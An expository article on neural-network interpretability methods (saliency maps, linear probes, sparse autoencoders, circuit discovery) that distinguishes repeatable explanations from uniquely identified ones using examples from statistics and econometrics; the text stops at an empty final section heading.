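# Determinism versus identifiability in explanations of neural network internals

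## Neural networks and four ways of explaining their internals

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers write programs that take a trained network and return an explanation of it, such as a heat map over an image or a diagram of the parts that carry out a task. Regulators have begun to ask for such material. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's "general logic". In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) considers what would happen if a provider met this requirement by filing a diagram of the network's working parts.

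Suppose a company files an explanation of why its language model completes the sentence "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom handed the bag to" with "Anna". The filing lists two hundred connections inside the network as responsible. An auditor reruns the program that identified them on the same network with the same settings, and gets the same two hundred connections. She records that she has confirmed the explanation.

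She has confirmed only that the program gives the same result each time it runs. A different set of two hundred connections might have passed the company's tests equally well, and rerunning the program would not reveal it. She also doesn't know whether the list would stay the same under other reasonable settings, or if the same network were retrained on the same data. Mahale considers an audit worth commissioning because "two auditors reach the same conclusion", but an auditor who copies every choice the company made hardly provides an independent check.

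### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. An image enters as the brightness of its pixels, and a text enters as one list of numbers, or vector, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The calculation proceeds in layers, and in the simplest case each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, the weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector that a layer produces for a particular input is its activation, which changes from one input to the next while the weights stay fixed. Anyone with the network's files can read all of these numbers exactly, so the difficulty lies entirely in interpreting them.

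The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{k} \exp(S_k)}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

Most current language models are transformers, and their layers have a particular arrangement. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every component adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. The components are of two kinds: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$, with normalisation steps left out, as

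$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus a sum of contributions. This additive form lets a researcher single out one component's contribution and replace it, and it also means that an early component can feed a much later one directly.

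A training program sets a network's weights. It starts with random weights, determined by a seed, and adjusts them in many small steps. At each step it calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error on some examples, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints, and an explanation initially applies to only one checkpoint. Two runs from different seeds need not arrive at the same weights, even if the finished networks perform equally well.

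### Saliency maps

A saliency map takes a network, one input and one output, and returns a score for every part of the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score of a class, say "dog". If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would supply the ranking. A deep network's score is nothing so simple. Near one given image $x_0$, though, a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that sum are the derivatives of the score:

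$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The program runs the network forward on the image, then uses backpropagation, which is also used in training, to compute the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel value. It takes the absolute value of each derivative and, for a colour image, keeps the largest across the colour channels at each pixel. The method needs no further training and uses no random numbers.

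The bright regions show only where a small change to a pixel would move the score most, though people usually read them as the part of the image on which the network based its decision. For a score of $3x_1 - 0.5x_2$, the map gives the first pixel 3 and the second 0.5, even on an image where $x_1$ is zero and adds nothing to the score. Whether the first pixel mattered on that image depends on whether "mattered" refers to the score's sensitivity to the pixel or the pixel's contribution to the score. The map also depends on which output is differentiated. Simonyan and colleagues use the logit. The probability of "dog" also rises when the score for "cat" falls, so a map of the probability measures something different. Barez and colleagues point out that neither map shows how the network represents the pixels or what it does with them from layer to layer.

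### Linear probes

A linear probe works on activations. The analyst picks a layer and a property, for instance whether a chatbot is about to refuse a request. She runs the network on a set of prompts, records the activation $h$ for each and labels each prompt by whether the network refused. A small program then fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

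comes as close as possible to the labels. The result is a direction, $w$, and a threshold: the probe classifies an activation as a refusal when $w \cdot h$ exceeds $-b$. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who fitted such classifiers at every layer of image networks, compared them to thermometers, because the measurement leaves the network untouched. Their probes had the same form as a network's own last layer, a linear map followed by softmax, so a probe measures how much of the property a simple reader could extract at that depth.

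*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through this example and argues that an accurate probe shows only that refusal is decodable from the layer. Such a probe does not show that the model represents refusal there, or that $w$ is *the* refusal direction, as people tend to conclude. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activation and the refusal, and the probe would score just as well. The information might also be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later layer.

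### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes, which can only find properties that somebody thought to label, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. Their appeal is that they might find features nobody had listed in advance. Many individual neurons, the single entries of an activation, respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that networks store more features than they have neurons, with each feature stored as a direction that spans many neurons. SAEs are meant to recover those directions.

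Its input is a large collection of activations from one place in a network whose weights stay frozen. An encoder turns each activation $h$ into a much longer list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b_{\text{out}}$$

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary. With activations of 1,000 numbers and a dictionary eight times as wide, the SAE has 8,000 entries, and a typical activation might draw on a few dozen of them. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

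$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Designers usually also fix the length of every dictionary entry at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving all the coefficients and doubling all the entries, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and the coefficients no sparser. After training, a person or a language model names a latent by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

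Researchers usually conclude from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that its features are the ones the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an ambitious hope of listing all of a model's features and using the list to guarantee that the model will not deceive anyone. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say this would require "a unique and complete list of atomic features", and dispute that SAEs supply one. The SAE loss function favors dictionaries that reconstruct activations using few active features, and has no term for whether those features are unique, complete or used by the network. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat an SAE as evidence for a sparse basis whose uniqueness still has to be established.

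### Circuit discovery

The company in the opening example used the fourth method, circuit discovery, which treats the network as a graph. Attention heads and MLPs are the nodes, and an edge connects two components when the output of one feeds the other. Researchers still favour GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, for this work because of its size. It has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and Mahale counts 32,491 edges between them when each head's three kinds of input are counted separately. The number of possible subsets of those edges has almost ten thousand digits.

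The analyst first pins the behaviour down with a set of prompts and a metric. For the sentence about the bag, the metric could be the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom". She then needs a corrupted prompt, perhaps the same sentence with Anna handing over the bag. The basic operation, activation patching, runs the network on both prompts, then runs it a third time on the original while substituting one component's activation from the corrupted run. The score of a component $S$ is the change in the metric $M$:

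$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

If "Anna" leads "Tom" by 3.0 on the original sentence and by 0.6 after the substitution, the component scores 2.4. The same operation works on a single edge.

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the algorithm of *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), works backwards through the graph from the output, patching one edge at a time and deleting each edge whose effect falls below a threshold. Edge attribution patching is faster and estimates the effects of all edges at once. It multiplies the derivative of the metric at each edge by the difference between the original and corrupted activations, so it relies on the same linear approximation as a saliency map. With either method, the analyst then tests whether the remaining subgraph is faithful. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes this test as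 ablating everything outside the subgraph, by replacing those activations with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and checking whether the behaviour persists.

Passing this check does not establish that a circuit is the mechanism behind the behaviour, though the literature often presents it that way. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that "validation is not identification" and list the assumptions needed for the stronger claim: the circuit covers every causal path, patching does not activate a parallel path that is normally idle, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

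### What can vary while the question stays the same

The auditor can test an explanation more strictly than a rerun does, in several ways. In each, she changes one thing, asks the same question about the network, and compares the answers.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain rerun) | Network, data, settings, seed | Determinism of the explainer |
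| The explainer's seed | Network, data, settings | Stability under the explainer's own random choices |
| The explainer's data or settings | Network and behaviour under study | Stability under the analyst's choices |
| The input | Network and explainer | Stability across similar inputs |
| The network's coordinates | Every output of the network | Invariance under reparameterization |
| The network's training run | Architecture, training data, procedure | Stability under retraining |

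Each row tests a different property, and a method can pass one test and fail another. A plain saliency map has no seed, so the second row is empty for it, but its dependence on the input is still an open question. An SAE starts from random weights, so its seed affects training from the first step. The fifth row covers changes that leave the network's computation exactly the same, such as reordering the neurons in a layer and rearranging the adjoining weights to match.

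Settings need the most care because changing some of them changes the question being asked. In circuit discovery alone, Mahale lists the discovery objective, the ablation method, the source of corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the level of detail, as well as the seed. Using a different threshold is plausibly another way to reach the same answer. Replacing activations with zeros instead of averages is harder to classify because it measures the effect of a different intervention. Two circuits that differ for this reason may both be accurate, each for its own intervention. The word "seed" can also mislead. In Mahale's study, the seed determines which prompts the program samples, so varying it belongs in the third row of the table.

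The table omits uniqueness because no comparison of this kind can establish it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes variation in results across seeds, datasets and settings, which ordinary statistics can handle, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well. If two runs produce different explanations that fit equally well, then more than one explanation is available. Matching results don't prove that there is only one, since the explainer may select the same candidate every time. For example, a program that finds two numbers adding up to ten, and is built to choose the pair with the smallest sum of squares, will return 5 and 5 from any seed and on any machine, even though 3 and 7 also add up to ten.

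## Determinism: getting the same explanation twice

The auditor who got the same two hundred connections from her rerun confirmed that the company's program is deterministic. To define this exactly, let an explainer $E$ take a network $f$, data $D$, settings $c$ and a seed $s$, and let $\omega$ stand for everything else that could affect a run, such as the type of chip or the other jobs on the machine. The explainer is deterministic if

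$$E(f, D, c, s;\, \omega) = E(f, D, c, s;\, \omega') \quad \text{for all } \omega, \omega'$$

The auditor has to decide when two outputs count as equal. Under the strictest standard, every bit must match. Under a looser one, two heat maps that differ in the seventh decimal place could count as equal. A procedure that makes random choices can be deterministic under either standard, because a computer derives its "random" numbers from the seed by a fixed formula. A deterministic procedure's explanation doesn't have to be correct, or even depend on $f$.

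### Where differences between runs come from

Many explainers use random samples because an exact calculation would take too long. Shapley values, for example, divide a network's score among the parts of an input. An exact calculation adds the parts one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in score, and averages over all possible orders. Twenty parts can be ordered in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways, so in practice programs sample a few hundred or a few thousand orders.

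Suppose a score rises by 1 only when the words "not" and "bad" are both present. When the words are added one at a time, the second gets all the credit, so the exact Shapley value of each is 0.5. With 100 sampled orders, the standard error is 0.05, so one run might give "not" 0.46 and the next 0.55. With 10,000 orders, the standard error falls to 0.005.

LIME, another popular method, hides random parts of an input, records the network's scores and fits a weighted sum to them. SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of $N$ copies of an image, each with fresh random noise $g_i$ added:

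$$\frac{E(x + g_1) + E(x + g_2) + \dots + E(x + g_N)}{N}$$

Once the settings are fixed, each of these methods estimates a definite quantity, and only the estimator is noisy. With more samples, results from different runs agree more closely.

Training an SAE with two different seeds can produce substantially different dictionaries. The order of the training data also affects the result, because each update starts from the weights produced by the previous examples.

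Even a program with no random choices can give different results each time it runs. Computers store only a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a detailed study of the consequences for language models. The researchers added the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers.

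Thinking Machines found that the order of addition in a language model changes with the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. For speed, the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches. Users can't control how many other people are sending requests, so the server looks random to them. Engineers often attribute the variation in models' answers to parallel hardware, because thousands of cores work at once and the order of addition depends on which finishes first. Thinking Machines found that this doesn't explain the variation, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) gave exactly the same bits each time.

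The effect on text can be large. The researchers asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most probable next token. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the team rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a test on a smaller model, the deterministic software took 55 seconds, or 42 after some tuning, to do a job that took the standard software 26 seconds. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies the number and version of the GPUs as further causes, and reports that in reasoning models a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different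 chain of thought.

Gradient-based explanations of a language model can also change between two runs on the same idle machine. Saliency maps and edge attribution patching need a backward pass as well as a forward one, and Thinking Machines point out that a common routine for the backward pass of attention layers adds numbers in whatever order the cores finish. The resulting change will usually be tiny. But in ACDC, an edge whose effect is almost exactly at the threshold could be kept in one run and removed in another, and every later decision in the search would then start from a different graph.

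### What repeatability is good for

If the program were nondeterministic and the auditor's rerun had produced a different list of connections, she could not have told whether the company had misreported its result, used other settings or had different rounding errors. With a deterministic program, she can dispute the list. She can also change one thing at a time and attribute any difference in the output to that change.

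In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Just 42 per cent of the latents matched, and because of this control they could attribute the mismatch to the seed.

Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate a model's answers and another to update its weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In one Thinking Machines experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training. When the engineers made the two programs' probabilities match bit for bit, training went smoothly, suggesting that the numerical mismatch had caused the collapse.

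### When a shared seed looks like agreement

Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but it can also make separate results resemble each other just because they share a seed. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for different layers of its Gemma 2 language models. Balagansky and colleagues paired the latents of SAEs from adjacent layers using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They found good matches, which suggests that a feature persists from one layer to the next.

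Paulo and Belrose then learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. They concluded that the match between layers probably depends on the shared seed.

Two SAEs with the same shape and seed start with identical dictionaries, so entry 500 in one layer's SAE begins as the same vector as entry 500 in the next layer's. If training doesn't move the entries far from their starting values, matching entries will still resemble each other at the end, whatever the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed such slow movement in their own SAEs, where the error levelled off early while the dictionary entries stayed near their starting values.

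The features may well persist anyway, since adjacent layers share most of the residual stream and should have much in common. Repeating the matching with a different seed for each layer would test this. The published match combines the effects of the network and the seed, and rerunning the analysis on the same files would reproduce both.

### Repeatable explanations that ignore the network

A program that returns the same heat map for every image and every network is deterministic but useless. Real explainers can come close to this. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness, takes only the image as input, yet its output looks much like a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison and proposed two tests to distinguish them.

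In their first test, they checked whether the map changes when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, with random ones in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. In the second test, they trained small networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

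The plain gradient map changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass and gives cleaner maps, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a coarser one, also failed the first test, hardly changing when the weights were random.

The result for integrated gradients was less clear. This method adds up the gradient along a path from a blank baseline image $\bar{x}$ to the actual image $x$:

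$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of a network, its Integrated Gradients maps still visibly showed the outline of a bird. But when they compared the maps numerically and kept the plus and minus signs, the rank correlation with the original maps dropped to zero almost as soon as randomization began. The factor $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ explains the difference, since an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image.

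### Replies to the sanity checks

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected to a preliminary version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Their short reply, *A Note about*, examined pictures of handwritten digits, which are nearly 80 per cent black. With a black baseline, the formula gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero for any network. If the analyst drops the signs, two maps that share that many zeros have a high rank correlation regardless of the other pixels. The correlation fell to 0 when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs. When they dropped the signs but left out the black pixels, it settled around 0.4, close to the 0.424 they measured between the products of an image with two unrelated random vectors. The later paper by Adebayo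 and colleagues reports the correlations both with and without signs, so this objection mainly concerns how people display and compare the maps.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a map might properly highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and for the trained network it highlighted the espresso. So the method depends on the weights, at least on some tasks. The plain gradient also passed these tests, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check may be too weak to choose between methods.

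A more damaging criticism concerns what the test rewards. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, one of the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. For two maps $A$ and $B$ it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Maps made of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to the lowest possible and they pass with top marks. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may account for part of their success.

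Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when only the upper part of a network is randomised. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $g$ is the upper part and $\phi$ the lower. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry signals past each block, the output scores remained correlated with the original ones after the team randomised single layers. The researchers also blurred regions of the image and compared the drop in the network's score with the map. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient and integrated gradients on this test.

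None of these critics defends a map that ignores the network, but their results make it risky to rank methods by how much their maps change. Even passing both a rerun and a randomisation test would not show that a method explains the network. A program that prints random noise, using a checksum of the network's weights as the seed, would pass both tests without explaining anything, because its picture is the same on every run and completely different after any change to the weights.

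### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) have since applied the same kind of test to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three random versions: the model before any training, one with all its weights replaced by noise of the same mean and variance, and one with the same replacement except in the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so even repeated words had different vectors.

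A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, based on the texts that activated each latent most strongly. To score a description, the researchers marked tokens in other passages and asked the language model to judge, from the description alone, whether those tokens activated the latent. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

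Their examples suggest why. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to the word "papers", and its description (written documents such as academic papers and court documents) was accurate. Random weights still turn the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find single words even when the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, where some latents covered many tokens and still had accurate descriptions, but latents in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The team therefore claims only that a high average score for descriptions is no evidence that SAEs have found learned computation. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

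Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment by keeping the network trained and making part of the SAE random. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, they froze either the dictionary or the encoder at its random starting values, or let each dictionary entry move only slightly. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for description quality, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when single latents were used to detect known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits of the model's knowledge.

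The restriction on movement still leaves considerable room for learning, because an entry could turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The team's tests on synthetic data avoid this ambiguity because the true features are known. When some features were much more common than others, SAEs of four designs reproduced 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent.

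### The dead salmon and the test against alternatives

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some reached statistical significance by chance.

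*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the problem with a language model. Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, a widely studied text model, random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a linear probe predicted this better than chance.

They propose a formal test to catch such findings. The analyst picks a statistic $T$, such as the accuracy of a probe, and computes it for the trained network and for $B$ networks with random weights. The p-value is then

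$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The comparison used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A trained network can pass at the usual 5 per cent level only by beating all 20.

On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer passed the new test, which compares the trained model with twenty random networks. A random network still carries information about which words are present, and words such as "awful" may be enough for a probe to work. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The film-review result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because a test with only twenty random networks could miss a real difference, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

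The researchers want the comparison to test a specific rival explanation, and fully random weights are only one option. Their third experiment asked whether a small Pythia model represents the locations of places. The initial vectors for place names might already contain this information, so the researchers kept those vectors and randomised only the layers above. The trained model's final layers still did better, which is evidence against that explanation.

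Méloux and colleagues call eliminating dead-salmon findings "a very low bar". Their test can show that a result depends on training, but two incompatible explanations of the same trained network could both beat all twenty random ones.

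## Identifiability: whether the evidence singles out one explanation

If two incompatible explanations of a network pass every test an auditor runs, she needs to know whether more evidence of the same kind could ever distinguish between them. Economists met this problem in 1915, when Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve (Lewbel 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). Demand had kept shifting, so the recorded prices and quantities traced out the supply curve. More years of the same records would not have corrected the mistake.

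Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps. The analyst first infers the probability distribution behind the observations, then infers the economic behaviour that produced that distribution. More data help only with the first step, so they cannot solve the identification problem, which arises in the second.

### The definition from statistics

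Suppose a model has an unknown parameter $\theta$, which may be one number or a long list, and each value of $\theta$ implies a probability distribution $P_\theta$ over everything the analyst can observe. Under the definition in Rothenberg's *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971), the parameter is identifiable if different values always imply different distributions:

$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Longrightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

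Two parameter values that imply the same distribution of the data are observationally equivalent. Even with unlimited data, an analyst would know the distribution exactly but could not choose between the two values.

Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give an example in the dictionary article *identification*. A measurement has a normal distribution whose mean is the difference of two unknowns, $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. If the mean is 2, the unknowns could be 5 and 3, or 12 and 10, or infinitely many other pairs. Their difference is identifiable because it is 2 in every pair that fits. Adding the assumption that $\mu_2 = 3\mu_1$ leaves only one pair, $-1$ and $-3$. But we can't test that assumption with the data, because some pair satisfies it whatever the mean is.

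All the values that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class, and a claim of identifiability is incomplete unless it specifies that class. Finding the right class is often enough. For example, the latents of an SAE have no natural order, so it doesn't matter if two dictionaries list the same latents in different orders. If reordering is the only freedom left, the dictionary is identifiable up to reordering. The result would be much weaker if the analyst could also mix latents together and fit the evidence equally well. Joshi and colleagues describe a case in which one solution has a latent for speech and another for music, while an equally good solution blends the two across several latents, so the labels "speech" and "music" would not mean much.

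Sometimes the evidence excludes some values of a parameter but leaves a range. Lewbel calls such a parameter partially identified, and the remaining values are its identified set.

A parameter value can also be distinguishable from every nearby value but not from a distant one. Rothenberg proved that, under regularity conditions, a value is distinguishable from all others in its immediate neighbourhood exactly when the information matrix has an inverse. This matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. Suppose a measurement has variance 1 and mean $\theta^2$. At $\theta = 3$, any small change in $\theta$ shifts the mean, so the value passes Rothenberg's test, but $\theta = -3$ gives exactly the same distribution. Similarly, an auditor who makes only small adjustments to an explanation could miss a completely different one that fits the evidence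 equally well.

### A regression with two identical inputs

Suppose a target is twice the first of two inputs, and the two inputs are always equal. An analyst who doesn't know the rule sees inputs (1, 1) with target 2, (2, 2) with target 4 and (3, 3) with target 6. She fits the weighted sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Since both inputs are the same number $x$, her prediction is $(w_1 + w_2)x$, which is always right if the weights add up to 2. The weight pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all have zero error.

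Least squares, the usual fitting method, solves the equations $X^\top X w = X^\top y$, where $X$ holds the inputs and $y$ the targets. Here they are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 14 & 14 \\ 14 & 14 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 28 \\ 28 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows give the same equation, $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, so the matrix has no inverse. A minimum-norm solver picks the solution with the smallest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. That sum is 2 for (1, 1), 4 for (2, 0) and 34 for (5, −3), so the solver returns (1, 1). It will return the same answer on every run, even after a million more rows of the same kind, but the answer is wrong because the rule doesn't use the second input.

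Dufour and Hsiao give the general condition that a combination $c_1w_1 + c_2w_2$ is identifiable exactly when the vector $c$ equals $X^\top X d$ for some vector $d$. In this example $X^\top X d$ is always a multiple of (1, 1), so the sum of the weights is identifiable, but the individual weights and their difference are not. They point out that different ways of solving such equations correspond to different restrictions on the weights. Here, using the minimum-norm rule amounts to assuming that the weights are equal. Using a program that drops redundant inputs amounts to assuming that $w_2 = 0$, and gives (2, 0), which happens to be right. Neither assumption comes from the data. If the analyst knew only that no weight was negative, she could place each between 0 and 2, which is an example of partial identification.

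If she can set the inputs separately, one more observation is enough to determine both weights. For the input (1, 0), the target is 2, so $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$.

### Determinism and identifiability combined

With a sampled average, the runs disagree although there is only one right answer. In circuit discovery, a program patches a component and records the effect on each of many prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the importance of a component $e$ as the average effect over the whole population of prompts:

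$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x}) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[S(e, x, \tilde{x})\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is its corrupted version and $S$ is the effect of patching. A program can compute $S$ exactly for any one pair. The average of $S$ over prompts also has one exact value, but nobody can run every possible prompt, so programs estimate it from a sample. As with sampled Shapley values, the results vary but are all estimates of the same number.

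Determinism and identifiability can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Identifiable | Not identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | The exact effect of patching one component on one pair of prompts | The individual weights on duplicated inputs, from a minimum-norm solver |
| **Not deterministic** | A component's average effect, from prompts sampled with a seed taken from the clock | The same individual weights, from gradient descent with a starting point taken from the clock |

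In the bottom right entry, gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Because the inputs are equal, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and one that starts at (4, 0) ends at (3, −1). Fixing the seed would make the program deterministic, but the weights would still not be identifiable.

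### Why instability and non-uniqueness are different findings

Now suppose the second input differs from the first by a small random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the target contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Both weights are now identifiable. But the standard error of the second weight is about $100/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ rows of data, which is 10 with 100 rows and 0.1 with a million. With 100 rows, one sample might put the second weight at 8 and the next at −11. An analyst who saw only these two results could not tell whether the weights were unidentifiable or just hard to estimate. Dufour and Hsiao report that, in finite samples, estimates of some identifiable models behave much like those of unidentified ones.

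Increasing the sample size helps distinguish a lack of data from a lack of identifiability. An estimator is consistent if it converges on the true value as the sample grows, and no consistent estimator exists for an unidentifiable parameter. The converse mostly holds. Deistler and Seifert (1978), in *Identifiability and Consistent Estimability in Econometric Models*, found conditions under which identifiability and consistent estimation are equivalent almost everywhere. Rerunning an explainer on increasingly large samples is therefore more informative than comparing two runs on samples of the same size. If the results keep disagreeing as the sample grows, a lack of data is unlikely to be the cause.

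Agreement is harder to interpret, because non-identifiability produces variance only if the estimator moves among the equally good answers. Méloux and colleagues write that non-identifiability appears statistically as high variance, and they treat unstable circuits as a possible symptom of both non-identifiability and the limits of finite samples. On the duplicated inputs, infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly, but the minimum-norm solver always returns (1, 1). Confidence intervals based on resampling the same kind of data would therefore have zero width.

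*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a Bayesian remedy. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability for each explanation before seeing the evidence, and updates it to a posterior. Méloux, Peyrard and their co-workers expect the posterior to stay spread over all the explanations that fit equally well. This spread exposes the problem, but its shape across these explanations comes from the prior. If the analyst gives the two duplicated weights independent normal priors with equal variance, her posterior for their difference is identical to her prior, even after a million rows, so she should report that she has learned nothing about the difference.

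Since matching runs cannot establish that an explanation is unique, proving it takes an argument from stated assumptions that no rival can exist.

### Why full access to a network does not settle the matter

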